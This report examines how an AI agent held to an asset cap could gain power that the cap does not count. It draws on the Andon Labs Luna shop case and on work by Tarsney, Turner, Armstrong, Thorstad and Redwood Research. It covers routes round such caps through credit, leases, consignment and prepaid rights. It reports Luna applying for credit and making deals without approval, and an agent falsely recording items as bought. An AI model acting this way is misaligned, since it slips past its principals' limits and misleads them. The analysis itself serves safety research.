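# How an AI agent under an asset cap could hold power the cap does not count

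## What a cap on an AI agent counts

An asset cap limits what an AI agent may own or spend. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. It sends emails, places orders, makes payments, reads the replies and picks its next step. In April 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests how such agents behave in real businesses, put an agent named Luna in charge of a shop. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, and had a budget of $100,000.

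Andon Labs had started smaller. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related firms, where agents decided what to stock, how much to charge and which suppliers to buy from. The agents could pay Andon Labs to help refill the machines. At the company's shop, Andon Market, an agent called Luna directed far more. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna designed the brand, chose the goods, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and picked the staff, using email, a phone line, security cameras and a company card.

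Reports differ on what kind of limit the $100,000 was. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) describes it as an instruction to spend less than that sum while turning a profit. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish report that draws on The New York Times, says the founders paid $100,000 into an account and handed over a debit card. The difference matters because each sale increases what the agent can spend from an account but does not raise a spending limit.

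The premises cost about $7,500 a month on a three-year lease, which comes to $270,000, or 2.7 times the budget. *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (Leib, 2026) loosely describes Luna as locked into that lease, but the two founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed it. Petersson told Business Insider that signing was among the things people had done for the agent. Under American law, a program cannot hold property or enter a contract in its own right, so the rent and everything else the shop owes are, strictly, the company's debts.

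Luna also directs two people's work day to day and has a strong say in who is hired and dismissed. It advertised on Indeed, held the interviews and chose two full-time workers, sometimes making offers three minutes into a call. The company is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, and several other reports confirm. When Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the wages, according to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. The first dismissal came in August 2026. One worker had come late to 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended parting ways,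 and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Luna also applied for a line of credit. Blockchain.News' *Luna AI Runs A Retail Store* (2026), relaying the newsletter The Rundown AI, adds that it did so without human approval. The application is better supported than the lack of approval, because bzh.life cites Andon Labs for the application but doesn't mention whether anyone approved it. Neither account gives an amount or a lender's response. An application doesn't expand what an agent can do until a lender accepts it.

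In *On Running a Real Business*, a post defending the experiment, the agent Luna mentions consignment deals with local artists and says that no human approved them beforehand. A shop that sells on consignment displays work that still belongs to the artist, and pays the artist only when the work sells. The post is Luna's account of itself, written to answer sceptics, which calls for some caution. But consignment is ordinary in retail, and it lets a shop fill its shelves without paying anything up front.

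Suppose someone had checked Luna's assets about two weeks after the shop opened. Leib reports that Luna had by then spent around $15,000 on goods and taken $2,000 in sales. Leaving aside rent, wages and decoration, it would have held $87,000 in cash and somewhat under $15,000 of unsold goods. That is about $100,000, much the same as before there was a shop. The total would not include the premises, the workers or the artists' pictures, and a credit line would add nothing until Luna drew on it.

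Luna achieved little of this itself. Its makers deliberately supplied the lease and the payroll, and the shop has done badly. It had made no profit by August, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reported that it was still losing money in September. The case matters here because the resources the agent could use far exceeded the sum in its budget from the first day.

### Why cap an agent at all

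One reason to cap an agent's assets is to limit losses. A principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, may accept that the agent will sometimes buy foolishly if the worst case is known. Luna ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale. A fixed budget keeps such mistakes affordable, but it sets the worst case only if the agent cannot commit its principal to pay more than the budget holds. Two workers at $22 to $24 an hour, the rates Spider's Web gives, would cost between $91,520 and $99,840 a year at forty hours a week. A three-minute phone call can set off spending on that scale without any payment during the call.

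The other reason for a cap comes from AI safety. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that agents with very different final goals would still have reason to acquire resources, since resources help with almost anything. An agent with an open-ended goal would always have reason to acquire more. The hope is that an agent that wants only a limited amount will stop when it has that much and leave the rest of the world alone. For this purpose, the cap is meant to keep the agent's influence small, and money is a stand-in for influence.

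That second purpose is harder to serve with a sum of money, because money is only one of several sources of power. Power here means the ability to change how likely various outcomes are. An agent's *counted assets* are the things whose value the checker adds up, and a *capped agent* is one with a cap on their total value. *Uncounted power* is any power a capped agent has beyond what its counted assets alone would give it. A *route* is a way of gaining uncounted power while obeying the cap.

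### Stocks and flows, gross and net

A *stock limit* caps the assets, including cash, that an agent holds at a given moment, and a *flow limit* caps what it spends over a period. An agent with a stock limit of $100,000 can still spend millions in a year if it sells as fast as it buys. If an agent instead has a flow limit of $100,000 a year, it can accumulate a fortune by earning more than it spends or by buying things that gain in value.

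A stock limit also needs a rule about debts. *Gross* counting ignores what the agent owes, while *net* counting subtracts it from the agent's assets. For example, the wholesale marketplace Faire offers trade credit that lets eligible shops take goods and pay 60 days later, and new shop owners can apply for a limit of up to $20,000. Luna is not reported to have used this credit, but an agent in its position with $100,000 in cash could take $20,000 of goods on those terms. Its gross assets would rise to $120,000, but its net assets would stay at $100,000 because the debt offsets the goods, and it would spend nothing on them for 60 days.

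The table compares this with three other things a shopkeeping agent might do. Each row starts with $100,000 in cash, and the count covers only cash, goods and securities such as shares and bonds. The value of the artists' work is made up for the example.

| What the agent does | Gross assets | Net assets | Spent in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys $15,000 of goods with a debit card | $100,000 | $100,000 | $15,000 |
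| Takes $20,000 of goods, payable in 60 days | $120,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Displays $10,000 of artists' work on consignment | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Has a three-year lease and pays the first month's rent | $92,500 | $92,500 | $7,500 |

Gross counting captures the trade credit, and a flow limit captures the cash purchase. The consignment doesn't appear in any column. The lease lowers the agent's counted assets by every measure, even though the agent now has a shop. A stricter definition of assets would help somewhat. Under American accounting rules, companies put leases of more than a year on the balance sheet, as a right to use the premises with a matching debt. A gross count taken from a full balance sheet would therefore rise by most of $270,000, but net counting would still cancel nearly all of that increase.

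How much of a cap an agent uses also depends on how its goods are valued. A boutique's 1,000 toilet-seat covers are worth something at cost, but perhaps very little at the price they will fetch. The shop's reported early loss depends on the same choice. Bzh.life puts it at about $13,000, which is exactly what Luna had spent on goods minus what it had taken in sales. If the figure was calculated that way, it treats all unsold stock as worthless and leaves out rent. A principal who valued goods that way would also let an agent fill a warehouse without getting any closer to its cap.

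A cap also has to specify whose assets it counts. Luna legally owns nothing, so a cap based on title would count zero. A workable cap has to cover what the agent controls, which may be spread across several agents. Lichtenberg reports that each Andon Labs business runs on a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. If each has its own wallet, a cap per wallet would let the group hold several times that amount.

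### Limits in the wallet and limits in the goal

A designer can build the cap into the payment tool, so that a purchase over the limit fails whatever the agent intends. The controls available for agents in 2026 largely follow those for company cards. Stripe, the payments company, lets businesses that issue cards through it limit spending per purchase, day, week, month or year, or over the life of the card, and allow or block types of merchant. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, offers "spend permissions", which let the owner of a wallet specify who may spend from it, in which currency, how much per period and between which dates. The allowance resets when a new period begins. Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds a signed record of what the user authorised the agent to buy, which can include a maximum price.

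These controls are flow limits, which measure the size, timing and recipients of payments. None of them adds up what an agent holds, and none applies when the agent makes a job offer by phone or agrees by email to pay a supplier in the autumn. A prepaid balance works a little differently because the agent cannot pay out more than the account contains, but incoming money raises that limit again unless the principal moves it out.

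A card limit also doesn't track who decided to buy. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, recounts that a worker asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna, the AI manager, agreed and then withdrew its approval, but the worker bought them anyway. The card limit would count this as an ordinary small purchase. The episode also shows that an agent's authority over people can be much weaker than its title suggests.

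A designer can instead build the bound into what the agent is trying to achieve. The simplest version makes the value of an outcome equal to the agent's assets up to $100,000 and flat from there on:

value = min(assets, $100,000)

This formula does not forbid the agent from holding more than $100,000. Once the agent is certain of that amount, another dollar neither helps nor hurts it. A designer who wants a prohibition has to add one, for example by subtracting value for every dollar over the limit. The formula alone does not settle whether an agent with either kind of bound would seek power to make sure of its $100,000, because that depends on what power is useful for.

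If an agent's goal is unlimited profit and the limit is only on its wallet, the agent has a standing reason to look for whatever the wallet does not measure. Putting the bound in the goal is meant to remove that reason, but the bound then depends on how the agent measures its own holdings, and agents can keep inaccurate records. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that bought supplies for a Fortune conference, recorded items as procured when it had not procured them. An agent that misjudges its own assets can exceed its bound unintentionally.

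Luna's limit was imposed from outside, and its goal, to make a profit, had no upper bound. Most of the evidence on agents and money comes from experiments of this kind. They can show which routes an agent can find, but they provide much less evidence about whether an agent would take those routes if its developers had trained it to want only a limited amount.

### Obeying the cap and breaking it

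This report covers ways an agent could hold power and still pass a perfect audit, because the auditor would find every dollar and the total would be within the cap. It does not cover agents that break the cap by hiding cash in an account the principal does not know about, reporting false figures, or moving money into a second wallet they still control. Those are failures of honesty or enforcement, and better audits are the natural remedy.

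It is not always clear whether an agent has obeyed its cap. Suppose an agent transfers $30,000 to a friendly firm the evening before a check and gets it back the next morning, which accountants call window dressing. If the firm was free to keep the money, the agent did hold less at the time of the check. If the firm had committed to returning it, the agent held a claim worth $30,000, and whether it obeyed the cap depends on whether the cap counts claims. Luna's credit application was within its budget either way, because applying for credit spends nothing. If Andon Labs had required approval for such applications, Luna would have broken that rule but not the $100,000 limit.

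### A trading agent with a $100,000 limit

In a simpler, made-up case, a company has an agent buy and sell goods on its behalf and invest any spare cash. On the last day of each month, the company adds up the agent's cash, goods and securities, and the total must not exceed $100,000. It counts cash at face value, goods at what the agent paid for them and securities at market price. The audit is honest and complete, and the agent always passes.

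As worded, the rule limits what the agent holds at a given time, and it counts gross assets, so a debt does not reduce the total. It applies on only twelve days a year, so the agent may hold $150,000 in the middle of a month if it is back under the limit by the end. The rule also does not restrict turnover. An agent that buys and resells $100,000 of goods four times a month trades $4.8 million of goods a year without failing a check.

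Suppose an agent with a $100,000 cap ends January exactly at the limit, with $50,000 in cash, $30,000 of goods and $20,000 in securities. In February it earns $8,000, which it has to get rid of by the end of the month. The rule does not specify how. The agent could pay the money to the company, which is presumably what the company intended. It could also pay a warehouse in advance for next year's space, or pay a supplier for first refusal on the next harvest. In each case its counted assets on 28 February are $100,000, but if it has paid the warehouse or the supplier, it starts March able to do things it could not do in January.

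## What power is, and when a cap makes an agent seek more of it

A trading agent can stay under its asset cap by handing its surplus money to the company or by spending it on the right of first refusal on a harvest. Either way it passes the same check, but it can do more afterwards if it bought the right. To describe that difference, we need a definition of power that doesn't depend on what anything would sell for.

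### Power as a range of reachable outcomes

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power using decision theory. An agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each plan it could follow gives every outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

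Suppose March can end in only three ways for the trading agent's company: it fills a large tea order, a large coffee order, or neither. With cash alone, the agent can pursue either order with a 60% chance of filling it, or do nothing and fill neither. A right of first refusal on a tea harvest raises the chance of filling the tea order to 90%. The agent can always ignore the right, so it still has every option it had before.

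This is the simplest of Tarsney's four versions. A stricter one requires the range to widen in every direction, so that the agent could do a little better whatever it wanted. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power roughly meet this requirement. The tea right doesn't, because it doesn't help an agent that wants to fill the coffee order. The other two versions allow us to swap the outcomes' labels before comparing the ranges. A right to a tea harvest and an equally good right to a coffee harvest then confer the same power, although neither range contains the other.

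Tarsney next asks what an agent would choose if nobody knew its goals. The model draws the goals at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and assumes that the agent maximises its expected value. Such an agent is more likely than not to choose the position with the larger range, and practically certain to choose it if the range is larger in every direction. In theory, then, there is more reason to expect an agent to seek money than to seek harvest rights.

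Many positions can't be ranked by power. One example has four possible outcomes and two kinds of power over them. The first lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that dreads one outcome and finds the other three perfect prefers the first kind, because it guarantees a perfect result, while the second gives only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that wants only one of the four outcomes prefers the second kind, because it gives a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. Tarsney uses a general form of this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals.

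Tarsney calls an agent that dreads only one outcome "easy to please". An agent that values its assets only up to $100,000 fits that description whenever most of its possible outcomes leave it with at least that much. It gains little from a chance at a fortune and more from protection against a shortfall.

### Power as an average over goals

A single number would be handier for comparing positions. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis that also proposes penalising agents for changing what they are able to do, measures power as the average value an agent could attain across many possible goals:

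power of a position = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of (best attainable value − immediate reward)

Each goal assigns a reward to every state of the world. The best attainable value is the total reward an agent would collect by acting perfectly for that goal, with later rewards discounted by γ, a number between 0 and 1. As Thorstad (2024) explains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, subtracting the immediate reward leaves out what the agent gets just for being in its current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

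Suppose an agent can move to any one of k states and must then stay there permanently. Suppose also that each goal gives those states independent random rewards between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The formula for the agent's power then reduces to k/(k + 1). Power is 1/2 with one state, 2/3 with two, 3/4 with three and 9/10 with nine, so each extra state adds less than the one before.

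An agent that has been switched off is stuck in a single state. An agent that can choose between being switched off and entering a room with three lasting states prefers the room under three quarters of these random goals. Turner proves more generally that, in a range of environments, the best policy for most reward functions keeps the agent running and its options open.

### Uncounted power, and some hard cases

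Comparing the agent with a *bare holder* of the same counted assets separates its uncounted power from the rest. The bare holder has the same cash, goods and securities and can buy and sell at posted prices, but has no contracts, contacts, special knowledge or permissions. The agent's uncounted power consists of the lotteries it can reach that the bare holder cannot.

Turner's average gives a rough estimate of uncounted power. If the bare holder could reach three lasting outcomes and a prepaid warehouse opens up a fourth, the difference is 4/5 − 3/4, or 0.05. An agent can have uncounted power and still be worse off overall, because a contract that opens up some lotteries may close off others, as a bad lease does for a shop.

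A skill counts as power under this definition, because an agent that bargains well gets more out of $100,000 than the bare holder does. The designer presumably wanted an agent that bargains well, so they may care only about what it has gained since it started work. In that case, they can give the bare holder the agent's original skills, so that only improvements count.

Knowing a useful fact also gives an agent power, though a checker adding up its cash and goods would not count it. Suppose one of two suppliers is about to go bankrupt. An agent that knows which one can be sure of ordering from the supplier that will deliver, while an agent that doesn't know has only an even chance. Tarsney points out that free information never narrows an agent's options, because the agent can always act as if it had not learned anything.

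An unused permission is harder to spot, since it leaves no trace in the accounts. If the company has authorised the agent to hire a van, the agent has that power even if it never hires one, because the definition concerns what it could do. An agent that doesn't know about a permission can't plan to use it, but it might discover the permission by trying, so a cautious checker would include it.

Tarsney illustrates the power that comes from a friend's willingness to help with a group of friends ordering pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but are so deferential that they would go along with any other suggestion. Each of them therefore has complete power over the toppings without owning anything or having asked for anything. They all have this power at the same time, so one agent's power need not come at another's expense. A friend who would agree to a request six times in ten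 gives an agent a 60% chance of getting what it asks for. If the friend would do the thing anyway, the agent gains no power, because the outcome is equally likely whatever the agent does.

### When a cap creates demand for uncounted power

Whether a cap gives an agent a reason to seek uncounted power depends first on whether that power can replace the assets the cap restricts. Suppose an agent has x units of counted assets and y units of uncounted power, and its results equal x + y. The agent gives up 1 unit of some resource, such as money or time, for each unit of x, and 2 for each unit of y. It wants to reach a target of 150 while giving up as little as possible.

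Without a cap, the agent meets its target of 150 by buying only x, since y does the same job at twice the price. With x capped at 100, it buys 100 of x and 50 of y, and its total cost rises from 150 to 200. All of its demand for y, the uncounted power, comes from the cap. If the target is only 80, the agent buys 80 of x and no y, with or without the cap.

The effect reverses if results equal the smaller of x and y. Goods and vans work roughly like this, because an empty van delivers nothing. To get results of 150, an uncapped agent needs 150 of each. If x is capped at 100, an agent can't get results above 100, so any y beyond 100 would be wasted.

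| Results equal | Target | Purchases without a cap | Purchases with x capped at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 150 | 150 of x, no y | 100 of x, 50 of y |
| x + y | 80 | 80 of x, no y | 80 of x, no y |
| The smaller of x and y | 150 | 150 of each | 100 of each, falling short of the target |
| The smaller of x and y | 80 | 80 of each | 80 of each |

Economists call things that can replace each other *substitutes*, and things that are useful only together *complements*. A supplier's promise to deliver within a day is a substitute for stock on the shelf. A promise of shelf space in someone else's shop is a complement to stock, because the agent needs goods to put there. A cap on goods would make the agent want the delivery promise more and the shelf space less.

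The example also assumes that the agent will reach its target whatever the cost. If the agent valued each unit of results at only 1.5, it would stop at 100 and buy no y, which costs 2 per unit. If it had no target, valued every unit of results at more than 2 and had 300 to spend, it would buy 100 units of x and spend the remaining 200 on 100 units of y. An agent told to make as much profit as possible is closer to this second case.

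Tightening the cap can therefore backfire. If the target is 80 and the agent can substitute y for x, it acquires no y under a cap of 100 but 20 of y under a cap of 60. A cap below what the task needs gives the agent a reason to look for power elsewhere, even though a low cap is the natural choice for a designer who wants to keep the agent's influence small.

### Agents that want only enough

The agent with a target of 80 leaves y alone because 80 units of x are certain to produce 80 units of results. In practice, assets can disappear and plans can fail. The easiest way for an agent to reach a limited goal might also be to become a different kind of agent.

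Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, makes the second argument. A *satisficer* accepts any option that is good enough, while a *maximiser* looks for the best one. The argument has four premises:

1. A satisficer is content with any plan whose expected value reaches its target. Armstrong's example has a target of nine paperclips, so it is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten.
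2. A maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected value, so by that measure it does at least as well as a satisficer in the same position.
3. If some plan reaches the satisficer's target, then turning itself into a maximiser and letting the maximiser carry out the plan will also reach it.
4. For an agent that can rewrite itself, this may be easier than working out a complicated plan.

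Armstrong concludes that we should treat satisficers as no safer than maximisers unless their designers find a reliable way to rule out such moves. The first three premises show only that a satisficer would find becoming a maximiser acceptable. The fourth has to explain why it would change rather than stay as it is, which depends on how easily it can rewrite itself and how it chooses between acceptable plans.

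A commenter on Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser to meet its target. A game show contestant's target is an expected nine paperclips. She gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she can take nine, or turn them down and get ten. She knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine and average 8.5, while as a maximiser she would choose the ten and average nine.

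This result depends on applying the limit to the average. Another commenter compared an agent that values min(average paperclips, 9) with one that maximises the average of min(paperclips, 9). The first agent would be happy with a one-in-10^100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, because the average is ten, while the second would much rather have nine for certain. On the game show, a tenth paperclip is worth nothing to the second agent, so it averages 8.5 either way and has no reason to rewrite itself.

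An agent that maximises the average of min(assets, $100,000) is of the latter kind. In reply to a similar objection, Armstrong said that such an agent is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function. That is correct, so the question becomes what a bounded maximiser does about uncertainty.

Suppose the agent has $100,000 and a 1% chance of losing it all before the next check, so its expected value is $99,000. If it finds a friendly firm that would cover most of its losses, cutting the risk to 0.1%, it gains $900 in expected value. Cutting the risk tenfold again adds $90, and a third time $9, but the gains never reach zero. Bostrom argued for this reason that an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips might never stop, since it could always check the count again. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, suggests as a research question how to ask an AI for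 ten paperclips without also asking it to use up the universe for slightly better odds of success.

Small costs can still stop the agent from trying to reduce the risk further. If each attempt carries a 0.1% chance that the company notices and confiscates everything, it costs the agent about $100 in expected value. The agent would then make the attempt that gains $900 but not the one that gains $90.

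An agent with a bounded goal loses nothing by spending surplus money on power. If it has $8,000 more than it needs, it has reason to spend all of it on even a tiny improvement in its odds of meeting the goal. This incentive disappears only if the agent has a better use for the surplus, or if acquiring power means giving up something it values.

In the research project SatisfIA, an agent instead tries to make the expected total exactly equal to its target. A goal of "exactly 100" prevents it from maximising, which a goal of "at least 100" would still allow. The project proves that, given a correct model of the world, the agent can meet its target if and only if the target lies between the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve. More power would help such an agent only if its target were outside that range, and extra certainty would have no value to it.

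However, a plan can meet a target on average and still lead to extreme outcomes. The project's example is an agent that has to restore the Earth's temperature and does it by randomising between an ice age and runaway warming. Similarly, a coin toss between nothing and $200,000 has an expected value of $100,000. The project therefore adds safety criteria for choosing among the many plans that meet the target.

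### From most goals to a particular agent

Turner and Tadepalli extended Turner's results to agents that don't choose optimally, including some that pick at random among good-enough plans. Any decision rule tends to favour positions with more options if changing its goal can easily redirect it from one outcome to another. But these results hold for most goals, not all, and a capped agent's particular goal may be an exception.

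*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates the claim that power would help agents with many different goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad in many ways, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if it were possible to get away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter. Arguments about AI catastrophe need the even stronger claim that many agents will seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

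Thorstad objects that Turner's theorems are about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, and that neither leads directly to human disempowerment. The objection is weaker here because an agent that obeys its cap while keeping its options open through prepaid warehouses and harvest rights already has power the cap does not count, even if it never threatens anyone.

Another of Thorstad's objections does apply to capped agents. Turner shows that power is attractive under most rearrangements of an agent's values, but an agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad describes an agent that gives shutdown a value of 3 and no other state more than 2. It would choose to shut down, even though many ways of shuffling those values would make it avoid shutdown. Designers choose a capped agent's goal, however imperfectly, rather than at random, so its behaviour is better predicted from that goal and what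 it would have to give up to gain the power on offer.

Thorstad also questions counting states, using an example in which "Dreamland" replaces the shutdown state. Dreamland is a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, Turner's theorem implies that most goals favour going there, so designers could make agents safe by telling them about it. If that seems absurd because a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Measuring uncounted power with Turner's average has the same problem. A thousand ways to arrange the same boxes in a warehouse are not a thousand useful options, so whoever measures the power has to decide which differences between outcomes matter.

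In the 2024 paper, Thorstad adds that power-seeking theorems tend to describe agents intelligent enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. Thorstad later asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would behave with real tools and money. Moral understanding is also a poor safeguard against most of what concerns the designer of an asset cap, because an action like buying the right of first refusal on a harvest isn't obviously immoral.

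Thorstad lists bounded utility among the ways to make an agent less willing to cause great harm for the sake of its goal. It may well do that, but it doesn't stop an agent with spare cash from spending it to become a little more certain of reaching that goal.

Tarsney defends the idea that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that this idea would predict much about agents in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for absolute power and seeking it is risky. A shopkeeping agent operates in that world. General theorems give its designer reason to watch for power-seeking, but they can't establish whether it will occur.

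### Giving the agent what it wants

If an agent with a limited goal seeks power mainly to make sure it reaches that goal, its principal could guarantee the goal instead. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a broader version of this proposal. It covers preferences that developers did not intend but could easily satisfy, such as a wish for high scores in training. The post compares these preferences to hunger, which a good person can feel but which would drive almost anyone to steal if they had no honest way to eat.

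Under this procedure, developers find a guaranteed reward that the AI values as much as, say, a 99% chance of the outcome it wants most among those that take few resources to provide. They then give the AI this reward as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. If all the AI's unintended preferences take few resources to satisfy, it has no reason to rebel unless its chance of success exceeds 99% multiplied by its confidence that the developers will keep providing the reward. If it is 95% confident that they will, it would need about a 94% chance of success.

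The company could satiate the agent that has $100,000 and a 1% risk of losing it by promising to make good any loss. If the agent is 95% confident in that promise, its risk of ending up with nothing falls to 0.05%, and eliminating the remaining risk is worth only $50 to it. An attempt to gain power that costs $100 in expected value is then no longer worthwhile, even if it would have gained the agent $900 before the promise. If the agent doesn't believe the company, it still has reason to find guarantees of its own.

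Finding out what an AI wants is hard too. When the post's author tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having its own preferences. In one of two runs it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for completing the task, and in the other it refused to choose.

Satiation can also make an AI's behavior worse. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious and misaligned. Once the easy motives are satisfied, the ambitious ones largely determine what it does next, although it could still lose its reward if developers catch it misbehaving. A satiated AI may also put less effort into its work because further rewards motivate it less.

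The proposal depends on the agent wanting a limited amount for its own sake. An agent that wants $100,000 to gain lasting influence would not be content with the money, and no amount would satisfy one told to make as much profit as it can. Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs' shop, has an open-ended profit goal like this, so a guarantee of $100,000 would give it no reason to stop looking for credit, suppliers or staff.

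## Credit and borrowing

Credit lets an agent use resources before paying for them. The borrower receives money or goods now and takes on a debt of the same value, so it is no richer, but it can do more because the debt isn't due until later. *Financial leverage* means using debt or similar claims to control more resources than one owns.

### The arithmetic of a loan

The trading agent may hold no more than $100,000 in cash, goods and securities at the end of each month. Suppose it already has $100,000 in cash when a bank lends it $400,000 for a year at 8% interest. Legally, the company is the borrower, but it is simpler to call the debt the agent's until we consider who has to pay it.

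On the day of the loan, the agent has $500,000 in cash and owes $400,000. If it spends the cash on tea, it has $500,000 of tea and still owes $400,000. Either way, its gross assets are $500,000, five times the cap, and its net assets are $100,000, so the loan breaches a cap on gross assets but not a cap on net assets.

The loan lets the agent do things it could not do before. For example, the agent can fill a customer's order for $300,000 of tea in a single delivery, which a holder with only $100,000 and no lender could not do, however well it traded.

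Debt also magnifies gains and losses:

return on own money = L × r − (L − 1) × i

Here L is total assets divided by the agent's own money, r is the return on the assets and i is the interest rate. The agent's L is 5. If tea gains 10% over the year, the agent earns 18% on its own $100,000, compared with 10% without borrowing. If the price of tea stays the same, interest costs the agent 32% of its money, and if it falls 13.6%, the agent loses everything. The agent could not keep an $18,000 gain under its cap anyway, so the chance to attempt larger deals may matter more to it than the higher return.

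### A credit line nobody has used

A credit line is a lender's agreement to lend up to a stated amount when the borrower asks. Luna, the agent running Andon Labs' shop, applied for one. If the trading agent has an undrawn line of $400,000, it has received no money and owes none. Its gross and net assets are both $100,000, the same as without the line, but it could bid for $500,000 of tea tomorrow morning.

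The credit line is useful even if the agent never draws on it. An agent that keeps $30,000 in cash for emergencies can put that money into stock once it knows it could borrow instead. This protection would appeal even to an agent with a limited goal. If its designer defined the goal in gross assets, an agent that had lost everything could meet the goal in full by borrowing $100,000 and leaving it in the bank.

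Whether the agent can draw on the credit line without breaking its cap depends on what it buys. If it draws $400,000 in February and still has the tea on the 28th, it fails a check of gross assets. If it spends the $400,000 on ten years of warehouse space, its gross assets are still $100,000, because the company counts only cash, goods and securities. Its net assets would be minus $300,000, so under a net check it could earn and keep another $400,000 before reaching the cap. Subtracting debts lets the agent hold more counted assets whenever it spends borrowed money on something the company doesn't count.

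### Suppliers, customers and collateral

Suppliers who allow 60 days to pay are lenders too. Say the agent takes $50,000 of tea on those terms and sells it within three weeks for $55,000. It then has $155,000 in cash and owes $50,000, so its net assets are $105,000. To pass the company's gross check, it would have to pay the supplier early, before the end of the month, and get rid of the $5,000 profit.

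Software increasingly advises suppliers on how much credit to give. PYMNTS's *Credit Is Being Rebuilt Around Real-Time Reality* (2026) describes a product from the business invoicing company Billtrust that recommends credit limits using data on 13 million business buyers. An agent with a good payment record might then get more credit without asking for it.

Customers lend to an agent when they pay in advance. If a café pays $50,000 in February for tea to be delivered in April, the agent's cash rises by $50,000 and it owes the café tea. A checker who subtracts only loans and unpaid bills would miss this debt and overstate the agent's net assets by $50,000. The cost of delivering the tea can change, because the agent may have to buy it at April's price.

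In a secured loan, the borrower pledges assets that the lender can take if the debt goes unpaid. The borrower can then buy more assets with the loan and pledge those for another. An agent with $100,000 of securities might borrow 75% of their value, buy $75,000 more, pledge those, borrow $56,250, and so on. Its total holdings approach its own money divided by (1 − the share lent), here $400,000 of securities with $300,000 of debt.

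*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) lists such "leverage loops" among the things agents can do on blockchain lending services. On Aave, one of the largest of these services, a user can set a multiplier on a deposit and have the borrowing, buying and pledging prepared as one order. An agent therefore needs little financial skill to build a large position, but it needs some to keep the position when prices fall. If the lender may sell the collateral once debt reaches 80% of its value, a price fall of only 6.25% would expose the $400,000 position to a forced sale.

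*Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (2026) gives this kind of choice to 15 AI borrowers, each running on one of three small language models. One option on their menu is to borrow to buy one to five tokens and add them to the collateral. If a borrower's position fails, the lending system seizes collateral worth the repayment plus an 8% bonus. Because borrowing is already on the menu, the experiment doesn't test whether an agent under a cap would seek it out.

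### The Happy Hour credits

An agent can also take on a large debt to a customer without intending to expand. In its August 2025 safety report, Andon Labs describes a vending-machine agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet. During a "Happy Hour", when the agent was selling everything at $1, a customer who wanted nothing in stock asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered $50 of credit for $1. A second customer then asked for 1,000 of these credits for $1,000.

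The agent first read this as $1,000 of credit for $1,000. Ben told it to recalculate, and it agreed to $50,000. Moments later it let Ben pay the $1,000 from the new credit. After another $13 of orders, Ben had $48,987 left to spend.

The agent later sent Andon Labs an urgent alert reporting an account balance of about $1,001, warning of bankruptcy and asking whether to revise its orders. Counting only cash, that balance is well within any plausible cap, but subtracting Ben's credit at face value gives about minus $48,000. The agent also described Ben's $1,000 as a major cash injection, although Ben had covered that payment with credit, so it is unclear how much cash had come in. The agent eventually cancelled the Happy Hour orders.

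This was poor judgement under pressure from customers, not an attempt to gain power. Andon Labs describes the credit as effectively a loan with abysmal interest, and reports that its agents often put pleasing customers ahead of profit. A customer had also asked this agent to rate people's trust and business value in every message, and it seemed to prioritise those scores over making money. The company found no power-seeking in its agents beyond what running a business normally requires. The case is relevant here because it shows that a bank balance can omit a debt almost 49 times its size.

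### Loans that fall between two checks

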